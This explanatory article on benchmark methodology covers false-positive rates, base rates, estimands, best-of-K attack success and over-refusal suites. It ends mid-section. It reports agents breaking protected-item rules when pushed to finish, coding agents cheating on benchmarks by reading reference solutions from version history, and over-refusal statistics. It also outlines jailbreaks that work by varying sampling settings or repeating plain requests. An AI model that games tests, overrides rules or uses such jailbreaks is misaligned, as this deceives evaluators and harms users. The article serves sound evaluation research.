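# Comparing Safety Rates Across Benchmarks: False Positives, Shared Test Cases and Confidence Intervals

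## What do violation rates and benign false-positive rates measure?

A safety benchmark is a collection of test cases for measuring how often an AI system does something wrong. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of runs in which the system broke a rule, or the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocked. Readers then compare different systems' rates in a table to decide which system is safer. Researchers still use terms loosely. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST released in January 2026, asked readers which terms the field should standardise.

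Many of the newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that can call tools (such as a mail search or a payment command) and act on the results. A trial is one run of a system on one test case. An agent's test case has to include an environment for it to act in. A fixture is a test case that researchers have fixed and versioned together with its environment (the files, tool outputs and starting state). *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 office scenarios of this kind. Each run gets its own work computer, a copy of the organisation's internal documents, a server for the work tools and a clock set to the scenario's weekday and hour. The 97 scenarios produced 13,968 trials across variants of each scenario, several test conditions and 12 models.

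A detector is a classifier that scores a text or an action and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors with a default threshold of 0.5. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as the description of a calendar event. Raising the threshold reduces flags on both harmful and harmless text, so a detector's error rates can only be stated for a particular threshold.

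The judge scores each trial. It can be a person, a crude rule that searches the response for certain words, or another language model, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes for tests in which researchers attack a model. The detector is the system being tested. People confuse it with the judge partly because the same software could fill either role.

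### The two-by-two table

Suppose researchers test a detector on 1,000 benign cases and 50 harmful ones. It flags 20 of the benign cases and 40 of the harmful ones. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the detector flagged it.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Benign | 20 (false positives) | 980 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

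"Positive" has its medical sense here: the test came back positive, and that is usually bad news. The two rates that matter most each come from a single row:

- benign false-positive rate = flagged benign cases ÷ all benign cases = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%
- true-positive rate = flagged harmful cases ÷ all harmful cases = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

The 10 missed cases give a false-negative rate of 20%, which is 100% minus the true-positive rate. In *TRACE*, a benchmark for models that screen other models' text, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that too many false positives block safe content for users, while too many false negatives let unsafe content reach them.

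Plainly harmless text can trigger a false positive. When a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the question triggered a downgrade by the safety filters, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In one of Liu's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password, and the tool returns one line confirming the update. PIGuard, one of the fifteen detectors, gives that line a score of 1.00. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would then fail the task, even though no attacker was involved.

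A false-positive rate also needs a stated denominator. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign tool outputs that Liu took from AgentDojo, a public agent benchmark. But an agent reads several outputs per task, and Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of them, so PIGuard would block 59.8% of the tasks. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as "false positives", so readers need the unit to tell which one they are seeing.

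Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, can be high even when the detector misses many of the cases it should flag. In the worked example, accuracy is 1,020 out of 1,050, or 97.1%. A detector that never flags anything would get 1,000 out of 1,050, or 95.2%, and catch nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that predict whether an agent's next steps will turn out to be risky. Most recorded steps were not risky, so models could keep a fairly high accuracy while missing a substantial fraction of the risky ones.

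Reporting one row without the other fails for a similar reason. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only guards that blocked none of 100 harmful inputs arriving by a channel other than plain text. They also blocked none of 200 benign inputs, so their output in that channel was constant, whatever the inputs contained. With only the harmful row, a reader could have blamed weak guards or an unusually clever attack. A third guard blocked 99 of 100 harmful inputs in the same test, but a guard that blocked everything would do at least as well, and readers need the benign row to distinguish the two.

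### Why small differences in the benign rate matter

The test set in the example had one harmful case for every twenty benign ones, a ratio that is rare in real traffic. On a day with one million benign requests and 100 harmful ones, the same detector, with its 2% false-positive rate and 80% detection rate, would raise about 20,000 false alarms and catch 80 harmful requests. About one flag in 251 would be correct, compared with two in three on the test set.

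The detector has not changed, only the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. The share of flags that are right is called precision, and *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for detecting phishing websites, gives the formula that connects the quantities. With r for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

precision = (TPR × r) ÷ (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r))

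When r is tiny, 1 − r is practically 1, and the false-positive rate accounts for most of the denominator. If the detector caught all 100 harmful requests instead of 80, precision would rise only from 0.4% to 0.5%. If it still caught 80 but its false-positive rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, false alarms would drop from 20,000 to 1,000 and precision would rise to about 7%. That is still low, but a team of reviewers might then be able to review every flagged request.

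Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. He assumed a modest installation that logs a million audit records a day and has two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then bother to react to the alarms. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the arithmetic does not depend on the technology.

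*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) repeats the exercise for 100,000 hypothetical interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of benign interactions through has a precision of 47.4%, so slightly more than half of its interventions are wrong. Precision therefore depends on both the detector and its traffic. Benchmark designers can't know what traffic a buyer will have, which is a good reason to report the two row rates, since neither depends on the base rate.

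A difference of a fraction of a percentage point can therefore be large in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier safeguard against requests for help with weapons refused 0.38% of live traffic, while the newer one flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. These rates include any correct flags, but harmful requests are so rare that the false-positive rates are probably close to them. Per million requests, the older system would stop 3,800 and the newer one 500. On a benchmark with 1,000 benign cases, the older system would be expected to flag about four and the newer one none or one, which is very little evidence for ranking them.

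How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic also has its Claude models assess each conversation for harm right after responding. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives a false-positive rate of 1% for this monitoring. Those flags lead to later review and don't block anyone. In Liu's setting, where a flagged output prevents the user from completing the task, the same 1% would be much more annoying.

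### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a batch of invoices. Company procedure requires two signatures on each, and one invoice has only one. The agent correctly pays the others, leaves that one unpaid and reports back. If a detector had blocked one of the properly signed payments, that would be a false positive of the safeguard. If nothing was blocked but the judge marked the run as a violation because the agent's report mentioned the invoice missing a signature, that would be a false positive of the judge. If the agent had paid that invoice, that would be a violation. All three can happen when a well-meaning user asks for ordinary work, and a carelessly made table could count any of them as "errors on benign tasks".

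The two-by-two table covers the safeguard's false positives. These occur in benign trials, which are runs on cases that call for no flag, block or refusal, and they measure needless interference.

A judge's false positives are measurement errors. If a judge wrongly marks 2 of every 100 clean runs as violations, an agent that never breaks a rule will still have a reported violation rate of 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the success criteria it is supposed to apply. They treat those criteria as an ideal that experimenters generally cannot consult directly, so researchers have to rely on the judge's verdicts.

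The same problem can enter earlier, when the test cases are sorted into harmful and benign. Wu and colleagues had three language models label each text and took the majority label. Liu replayed a benchmark's correct tool calls in an attack-free environment, so the outputs were benign by construction. For the attacked versions, Liu compared each output with its clean counterpart, because a plain search for the attacker's words would have missed injections where the benchmark had re-wrapped the lines. The search could therefore have labeled injected outputs as benign, and a detector's correct flags on them would have counted as false positives.

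Business Today reports that when monitoring Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These are true-positive rates if the expensive classifier is right. They exclude harmful conversations that both systems miss.

An agent's violation rate is the share of trials in which it did what the benchmark's rule forbids, whether or not a safeguard was in place. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, the user means well, but the agent can finish the job completely only by changing something it must leave alone, such as mailboxes under a litigation hold. Code checks the tool logs and the final state of the server to see whether the protected item changed. When the user stated the rule in the request, the 12 models broke it in 4.7% of trials on average. When the rule appeared only in an internal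 document and the test software kept prompting the agent to finish, they broke it in 43.6%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) studies similar behaviour in agents that break constraints to improve their results on a performance target, with no attacker present and no instruction to do so. In these tests, "benign" describes the assignment, and the agent's actions may still be harmful.

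An idle system looks good on violation rates, as it does on the detector's row rates. An agent that does no work breaks no rules, just as a detector that never flags anything has a benign false-positive rate of zero. Lee and colleagues noticed that one small model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the job. For every scenario, they had included a version without the rule, in which the same action is allowed. An agent that still avoids the action is being too cautious, and its low violation rate when the rule is present deserves less credit.

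A column headed "Errors on benign tasks (%)" could hold PIGuard's 29.5, the 1 reported for Anthropic's monitoring, and the 1.0 that Lee and colleagues measured for the model GLM 5.3 under their harshest condition. Sorting the column would show a tie for the lowest error rate between a monitor that sometimes flags harmless conversations and an agent that sometimes breaks company rules. Careful labels would prevent that mistake, but they would not be enough for two numbers that are both correctly labeled "benign false-positive rate" but come from different benchmarks, with different harmless cases, thresholds, judges and numbers of trials. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, 0.65 is indisputably larger than 0.40, but concluding that one method is superior to another is a claim about quantities that the two numbers only estimate. Putting the numbers in one column invites readers to draw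 that conclusion for every pair of rows, whether or not the numbers support it.

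## When do two rates measure the same thing?

Suppose that in a medical trial, 40% of patients on the standard treatment were alive after three years, compared with 65% on a new one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate how the two treatments would do among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate the estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to explain when a comparison of two safety rates makes sense. If the trial had compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, the comparison would have been worthless, however many patients it recruited and however accurate both percentages were, because more people survive two years than three whichever treatment they take. They write that no reasonable medical study would do this, but they find that the equivalent mistake is common in comparisons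 of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a model to comply, so it is a violation rate measured under attack.

### Four choices that fix the estimand

What a violation rate estimates depends on what counts as a violation, which cases the rate is meant to represent, the test conditions, and how several attempts at one case are combined into a single result.

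A small change in what counts as a violation can change a study's conclusion. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) scored both the reasoning and the answers of Qwen3, an open model whose thinking mode users can switch on and off. The 8-billion-parameter version gave unsafe final answers to 18.3% of harmful prompts with thinking off and 20.0% with it on, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When harmful reasoning also counted as a violation, the unsafe rate rose clearly at all four model sizes, by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. Which rate is more useful depends on who can read the reasoning. Users of an open model can usually see it, while companies that sell access to a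 model usually hide it.

The choice of test cases affects a rate because cases differ in difficulty. Some studies conclude from attack success rates that a model is more vulnerable in one category of harm than another. Chouldechova and colleagues object that nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories, so the hate speech prompts may be harder for the model to handle safely than the adult content prompts. The comparison would be reasonable if the prompts in each category were a sample of the harmful requests that users actually send. It would then show where the deployed system fails more often, but not where it is inherently weaker.

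The conditions include the model's settings, the tools it has and what the attacker knows. An attacker may tune an attack on the prompts used to score it or on different ones. Success on the tuning prompts is a poor predictor of success on new ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues require both conceptual coherence and valid measurement for a fair comparison. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands (the quantities being estimated) would make sense even if researchers knew both exactly. Valid measurement means that the reported rates are good estimates of those estimands. Confidence intervals establish neither, since they only describe how much a rate would vary from sample to sample. For example, a narrow interval around a two-year survival rate doesn't make that rate an estimate of three-year survival.

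Measurement can fail even when the estimands match. One large study of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) used 160 prompts, each meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. With no attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. These rates are less alarming given that the prompts include mild requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and concluded that complying would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. The jailbreak study had reported its highest attack success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, at over 80%.

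The judge can also introduce errors, and these distort a comparison when the judge is more accurate on one system's responses than on another's.

Testing every system on the same benchmark removes many differences, but the resulting rates may still not measure the same thing. If a developer has trained its newest model on the benchmark's questions, for example, that model's rate is no longer comparable with the others. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. To compare toxic speech in English and French, researchers need different test sentences and possibly different judges, but they can still apply one definition of toxic speech.

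### 392 attempts against one

Their main example comes from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. It proposed a very simple jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues compared this with GCG, an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request so that the model complies. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the new method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

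However, the two methods got different numbers of tries. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps and then generated one response per request. For their own method, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge then assessed that one.

If a single response has a chance p of being harmful, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in K attempts is

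1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 (p = 1%), an attacker who makes 392 independent attempts (K = 392) has a 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once. If p is 0.1%, the chance is 32%.

The 392-attempt rate is useful to someone who can query a model hundreds of times, and the single-attempt rate is useful to someone who gets one try. But comparing 0.89 with 0.31 doesn't show which method is better, because nobody knows what GCG would have scored with 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG those tries by testing 392 of the strings it produced during its search.

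They also reran part of the experiment to see what varying the settings contributed. Using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests, they drew 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The average chance that a single response was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The chance that at least one of the 49 responses was harmful rose as the settings became more random.

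This is possible because the average doesn't show how the chance of compliance varies between requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Its rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If it instead has a 20% chance of complying with each request, the one-attempt rate is also 20%, but after 49 attempts almost every request has succeeded at least once. Llama 2 moved some way from the first pattern towards the second. More random settings lowered the chance for many requests but raised it for many others from almost zero to a small value, and 49 attempts were enough for those requests to succeed at least once.

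Repeating a harmful request is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling and no jailbreak, and at least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new jailbreak should show that the jailbreak beats sending the plain request 50 times.

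Readers often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports. Suppose one attack template works on half of the requests and a second template works on the other half. The success rate is 100% if a request counts as broken when any template works, but 50% if researchers report the single best template. Papers have used the name "Top-1" for both. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Unless the original researchers logged every attempt, nobody can recompute the rate afterwards.

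### The same arithmetic for false alarms

The formula also applies to false positives. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign tool outputs and 59.8% of benign tasks. If flags were independent, these rates would correspond to about 2.6 outputs per task. With ten outputs per task, the same 29.5% rate would block 97% of tasks. The same detector will therefore block a higher percentage of tasks on a benchmark with longer tasks, even if the individual outputs are no harder to classify.

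False positives accumulate across rules as they do across outputs. If a safeguard checks each action against 23 rules, and each rule wrongly fires on 1% of clean actions, then with independent errors it interrupts 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%, of clean actions. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 1% (if all the rules misfire on the same actions) to 23% (if no two rules misfire on the same action).

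Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured both rates for such a safeguard. Most of the systems he tested were decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of writing text. Each system scored a coding agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, against 23 rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. The two rates were false positives per rule label, meaning one rule's verdict on one action, and the share of 252 entirely clean actions on which any rule fired. Beno ran the models with one-sentence rule definitions and again with examples added. The third column below applies the formula for independent errors to his per-label rates.

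| Model and rule text | False positives per rule label | Interruptions if errors were independent | Clean actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions, definitions only | 2.70% | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Jev 1.14, definitions only | 2.49% | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.83% | 17.4% | 4.8% |
| Liquid d1-ultra, with examples | 0.23% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

With definitions only, Jev 1.14 looks slightly better than OpenAI's model per label but clearly worse per action, with 77 interruptions against 55. With examples, Liquid d1-ultra has less than a third of Jev's per-label rate but interrupts slightly more clean actions (15 against 12, a difference too small to mean much). A buyer who wants to know how often a model would interrupt developers could pick the wrong one by comparing per-label rates.

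The formula predicts the last column badly for two reasons. First, errors cluster, since an action that causes an error on one rule often causes an error on another. Second, the rates have different denominators. The per-label rate covers every case in which a rule did not apply, and only about a quarter of those cases come from the 252 clean actions. Most of the rest come from hazardous actions that some other rule correctly flagged. For example, a command that force-pushes to a repository might also trigger the rule about discarding local changes. That would be a false positive for the second rule, but it would not interrupt any harmless work. The interruption rate therefore has to be measured directly, because it can't be calculated from the per-label rate.

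Counting per action instead of per rule raises the false positive rate but lowers the miss rate. With definitions only, Jev missed 10.7% of the individual rule violations, but it missed every violation in only 3.1% of the hazardous actions. Many actions broke several rules, and one correct flag is enough to stop an action.

Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses these rules, and the actions were synthetic, so 30.6% is not a forecast for real developers. But his advice to measure interruptions per action seems right for any safeguard where a single flag stops the work.

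### What goes in the denominator

A rate also changes when researchers leave some trials out. Latif and colleagues ran 1,200 harmful prompts through VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and judged 18.3% of its final answers unsafe. But the model produced a final answer for only 63.8% of the prompts. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7% (140 of 1,200), and counting them all as unsafe would raise it to about 48%.

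Latif and colleagues rightly reject the 11.7%, because a missing answer is not a refusal. But the 18.3% covers only the prompts that VibeThinker answered, which may not resemble the others. In the same test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered at least 94% of prompts, and 21.8% of its answers were unsafe. VibeThinker has the lower unsafe rate among recorded answers, but over a third of its trials are missing, far more than would be needed to reverse a gap of 3.5 points.

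Researchers sometimes disguise a request by encoding it. A model that can't decode the text gives no harmful help, so it gets the same score as a model that understood the request and refused.

Failed calls to a safeguard raise the same issue. If the service behind one of Beno's models returned an error on a hazardous action, he counted it as a miss. An error on a clean action triggers a request for human approval, which interrupts the developer just as a false positive would, but he reports those cases separately. Other conventions would be defensible, but all the rates in a table need to follow the same one. Otherwise, an unreliable service could look cautious or permissive depending on who tested it.

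Which trials count sometimes depends on the system's behaviour. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for coding agents that had passed a benchmark task by cheating, for instance by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. They calculated each model's violation rate over the tasks it had passed. On SWEBench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73.5%), and Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 of the 36 it passed (11.1%).

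Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues explain that a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from that model's denominator. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 66.7%. Keeping all 49 tasks and counting a failure as no violation would put Fable 5.1's rate at 8.2%. The drop is large under any of these choices, so the conclusion holds here, though it might not have if the gap had been only five points.

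A violation rate also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each task. Luo and colleagues allowed several attempts at a task and counted the task as a violation if any passing attempt involved cheating. Under that rule, an agent that cheats in 10% of its attempts has an expected rate of 10% with one attempt per task and 41% with five, if the attempts are independent and all pass. A model that cheats less often per attempt could therefore have a higher violation rate than another model if it gets more attempts. Luo and colleagues also did not equalise the models' access to the network or to version history, so they call their comparisons descriptive.

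### How common are such mismatches?

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each one defines its metrics. Metrics with the same name often measure different things. A "safety score" can be the share of cases in which a model leaked nothing forbidden, an average over personalised safety criteria or a weighted score for medical safety. Refusal rates are even harder to compare, because a high rate is good on a benchmark of harmful requests but bad on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse safe ones.

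Some benchmarks also report a joint rate. NESSiE, for example, gives credit only if a model both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information in a paired case. A model that scored 80% on each part separately could have a joint rate anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of its failures fell on the same pairs.

Solanke gives examples of these collisions but no count, and he acknowledges that a systematic count would strengthen the argument. His examples show that shared names are unreliable, but not how often they make a published comparison wrong.

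*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct check, which compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks constraints to meet a performance target.

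Some models ranked very differently across the benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the highest violation rates on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%) but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate on ODCV-Bench (12%), but the planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against it every time.

Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. They got 0.10, which is slightly less agreement than chance would predict, since four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. About 94% of random sets would have agreed at least as well (p = 0.94).

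That is weaker evidence of a measurement problem than it may sound. The four benchmarks test different risks, and a model that refuses criminals may still be gullible about text in an email. Li and colleagues themselves say that the result is consistent with independent dimensions of safety. If so, each benchmark could be measuring its own estimand perfectly well, and the error would lie in treating any of them as a measure of "safety". In support of this, the rankings agreed closely across four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces, which share a risk and a scoring method. (Only five models completed the fifth.)

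The check also had little power to find agreement. One model lacked a score on AgentHarm, so W covers 11 models. On InjecAgent, ten of these had no violations and the other had one in 50 trials, so a single trial determines a quarter of the ranking data. On AgentHarm, the five lowest-scoring models had two or three violations in 50 trials. A better test of whether benchmarks are interchangeable would use several meant to measure the same risk, with enough trials to distinguish the models.

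Li and colleagues compare unsafe rates that measure different things when they argue that more realistic test environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They cite rates of 50% to 86% on OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools, and 23.9% on ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools. But the 50% to 86% covers only tasks that OpenAgentSafety classed as vulnerable, and the 23.9%, as they describe it elsewhere in the paper, is the failure rate of the safest agent that ToolEmu tested. Realism may well matter, but this comparison can't show that it does, because the rates differ in too many other ways.

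### What a reported rate should come with

Of the 45 benchmarks and related resources that Li and colleagues surveyed, 26 omitted basic information such as the number of tasks or tools. They propose a minimum standard for future benchmarks. Designers would report, among other things, the threat model, the realism of the environment, the refusal rate on benign tasks, the variation between runs with 95% confidence intervals, and how they audited any language model used as a judge. This standard would be a clear improvement, but it does not cover how attempts are combined into a result or how missing trials are handled, so a comparison of 392 attempts with a single attempt could still meet it.

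Solanke's proposal would fill part of that gap by having every benchmark release include a registry that states each metric's exact meaning, the type of judge, the aggregation rule and any departure from the standard definition. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the judge's accuracy separately for each system they compare. Reporting all this takes little work because the people who ran the test already know most of it.

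A useful record for a single number might be short. For example, the 30.6% for Jev 1.14.0 is the share of 252 clean actions on which at least one of 23 rules reached a score of 0.5. The actions come from a synthetic test set that Beno sealed before running any model. Jev received the proposed action and one-sentence rule definitions, but not the user's request or any facts about the project. Service errors are counted separately.

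The 4.8% for the same model has the same record as the 30.6% except that its rule text included examples, so the difference of 25.8 points is a fair estimate of the effect of the fuller text on those actions. PIGuard's 59.8% has a different record in almost every respect: the unit is a task, the inspected text is what a tool returned, and the detector looks for planted instructions rather than risky commands. Subtracting 30.6 from 59.8 therefore wouldn't give a meaningful result.

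## How much does the choice of benign cases change a false-positive rate?

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in one public test set and 45.2% of those in another. Jordan (2026) measured both rates in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* with the same settings and the same two judges, so the gap of more than 40 points comes from the prompts. A false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of harmless case it covers.

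### Where benign cases come from

The easiest source of benign cases is a dataset unrelated to safety. For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Sing Team ran several guardrails (detectors that screen a model's inputs and outputs) on maths problems, short programming tasks, science questions and a general collection of instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the maths or programming queries, 0.05% of the science questions and 0.25% of the general instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 also flagged no maths or programming queries, but flagged 2.86% of the science questions. These rates estimate how often a safeguard interferes with everyday work.

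Refusal rates also vary across everyday tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 older open models to classify texts while playing a persona, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I'm sorry". On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% when rating politeness, and 14.7% when rating offensiveness. Llama 2 13B refused 12.6% of the time on the first task and 87.4% on the last. Rating offensive text is a normal part of content moderators' work, and a benign set without it would have missed the highest of these refusal rates.

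Over-refusal benchmarks consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Such a set might include a question about how to kill a computer process. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first of these benchmarks, with 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench scaled the idea up to 80,000 prompts. A false-positive rate on these sets shows how easily alarming words or topics mislead a system. It doesn't predict how many users will be refused, because most people's requests don't resemble these prompts.

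Researchers can also choose prompts because a model refuses them. For the main experiment, Jordan needed requests that models would refuse, so that the next message could ask for less. Of 400 candidate questions, most of which asked for a harsh opinion about real institutions, Jordan kept only those that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, then removed near-duplicates. Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the 60 remaining questions when asked again, and GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 58.8%. That selection suited the experiment, but it would make a very unfair over-refusal benchmark, because Opus 5 was the only model that had to refuse a question for it to be included.

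Professional requests in sensitive fields are harder to collect, because someone has to decide which ones are legitimate. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version (dual-use research can serve both medicine and weapons). In one task, the user wants a new protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Only refusals of the benign version count as false positives. The 19 models they tested refused between 0% and 91.5% of the benign versions.

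A rate measured on live traffic comes closest to what a company deploying a safeguard wants to know. The 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its newer classifier is a share of real requests. But nobody has labelled all those requests as harmful or harmless, traffic differs between companies, and outsiders can't rerun the test. People who expect a refusal may also stop asking, which would lower the rate without improving the safeguard.

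### Which suites still separate models?

Jordan pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public suites and gave each prompt once to each of six models. Two judge models from other companies had to agree before a reply counted as a refusal. The table gives the refusal rates, in percent, for the prompts labeled benign.

| Suite | Prompts | Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
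|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| OKTest | 300 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| JailbreakBench (benign part) | 100 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 32.8 |
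| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 45.2 |

XSTest, OKTest and CoCoNot no longer separate these models. On XSTest, the best models refused one prompt and the worst refused seven. On CoCoNot, refusals ranged from zero to two. The same models refused between 15% and 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, so low refusal rates on the other three benchmarks don't show that developers have solved over-refusal.

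OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject give very different rates but almost the same ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 come third to sixth on both, in that order, and only Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are nearly tied, swap places. The choice between these two suites therefore hardly affects a comparison of models tested on the same suite. Comparing one model's OR-Bench-Hard rate with another's FalseReject rate, however, would be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro (19.3% on OR-Bench-Hard) would look less than four points worse than Opus 5 (15.7% on FalseReject), although the gap is over eleven points on either suite.

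The ranking may not hold in a specialised field. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8% of the benign biology requests in RefusalBench, far below its rates on the two hard suites. The studies used different judges and different system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's message), which may explain part of the difference.

The table also omits many of the requests that Opus 5's users would see blocked. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before or while the model answers, and Jordan counted those blocks separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 itself refused a further 6.2%. The combined rate of 23.6% would move Opus 5 from the lowest of the six to the third highest. The other companies' systems also blocked some prompts, but too few to change that position even if every block had been on OR-Bench-Hard. A customer choosing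 a service needs the combined rate, though 6.2% is the right figure for studying how the model itself reacts to conversation.

### Why refusal rate misranks models

RefusalBench has the subtitle *Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts*. A model's overall refusal rate there mixes refusals of benign requests, which are mistakes, with refusals of dual-use requests, which may be right. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other, a measure called Youden's J:

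J = refusal rate on risky requests − refusal rate on benign requests

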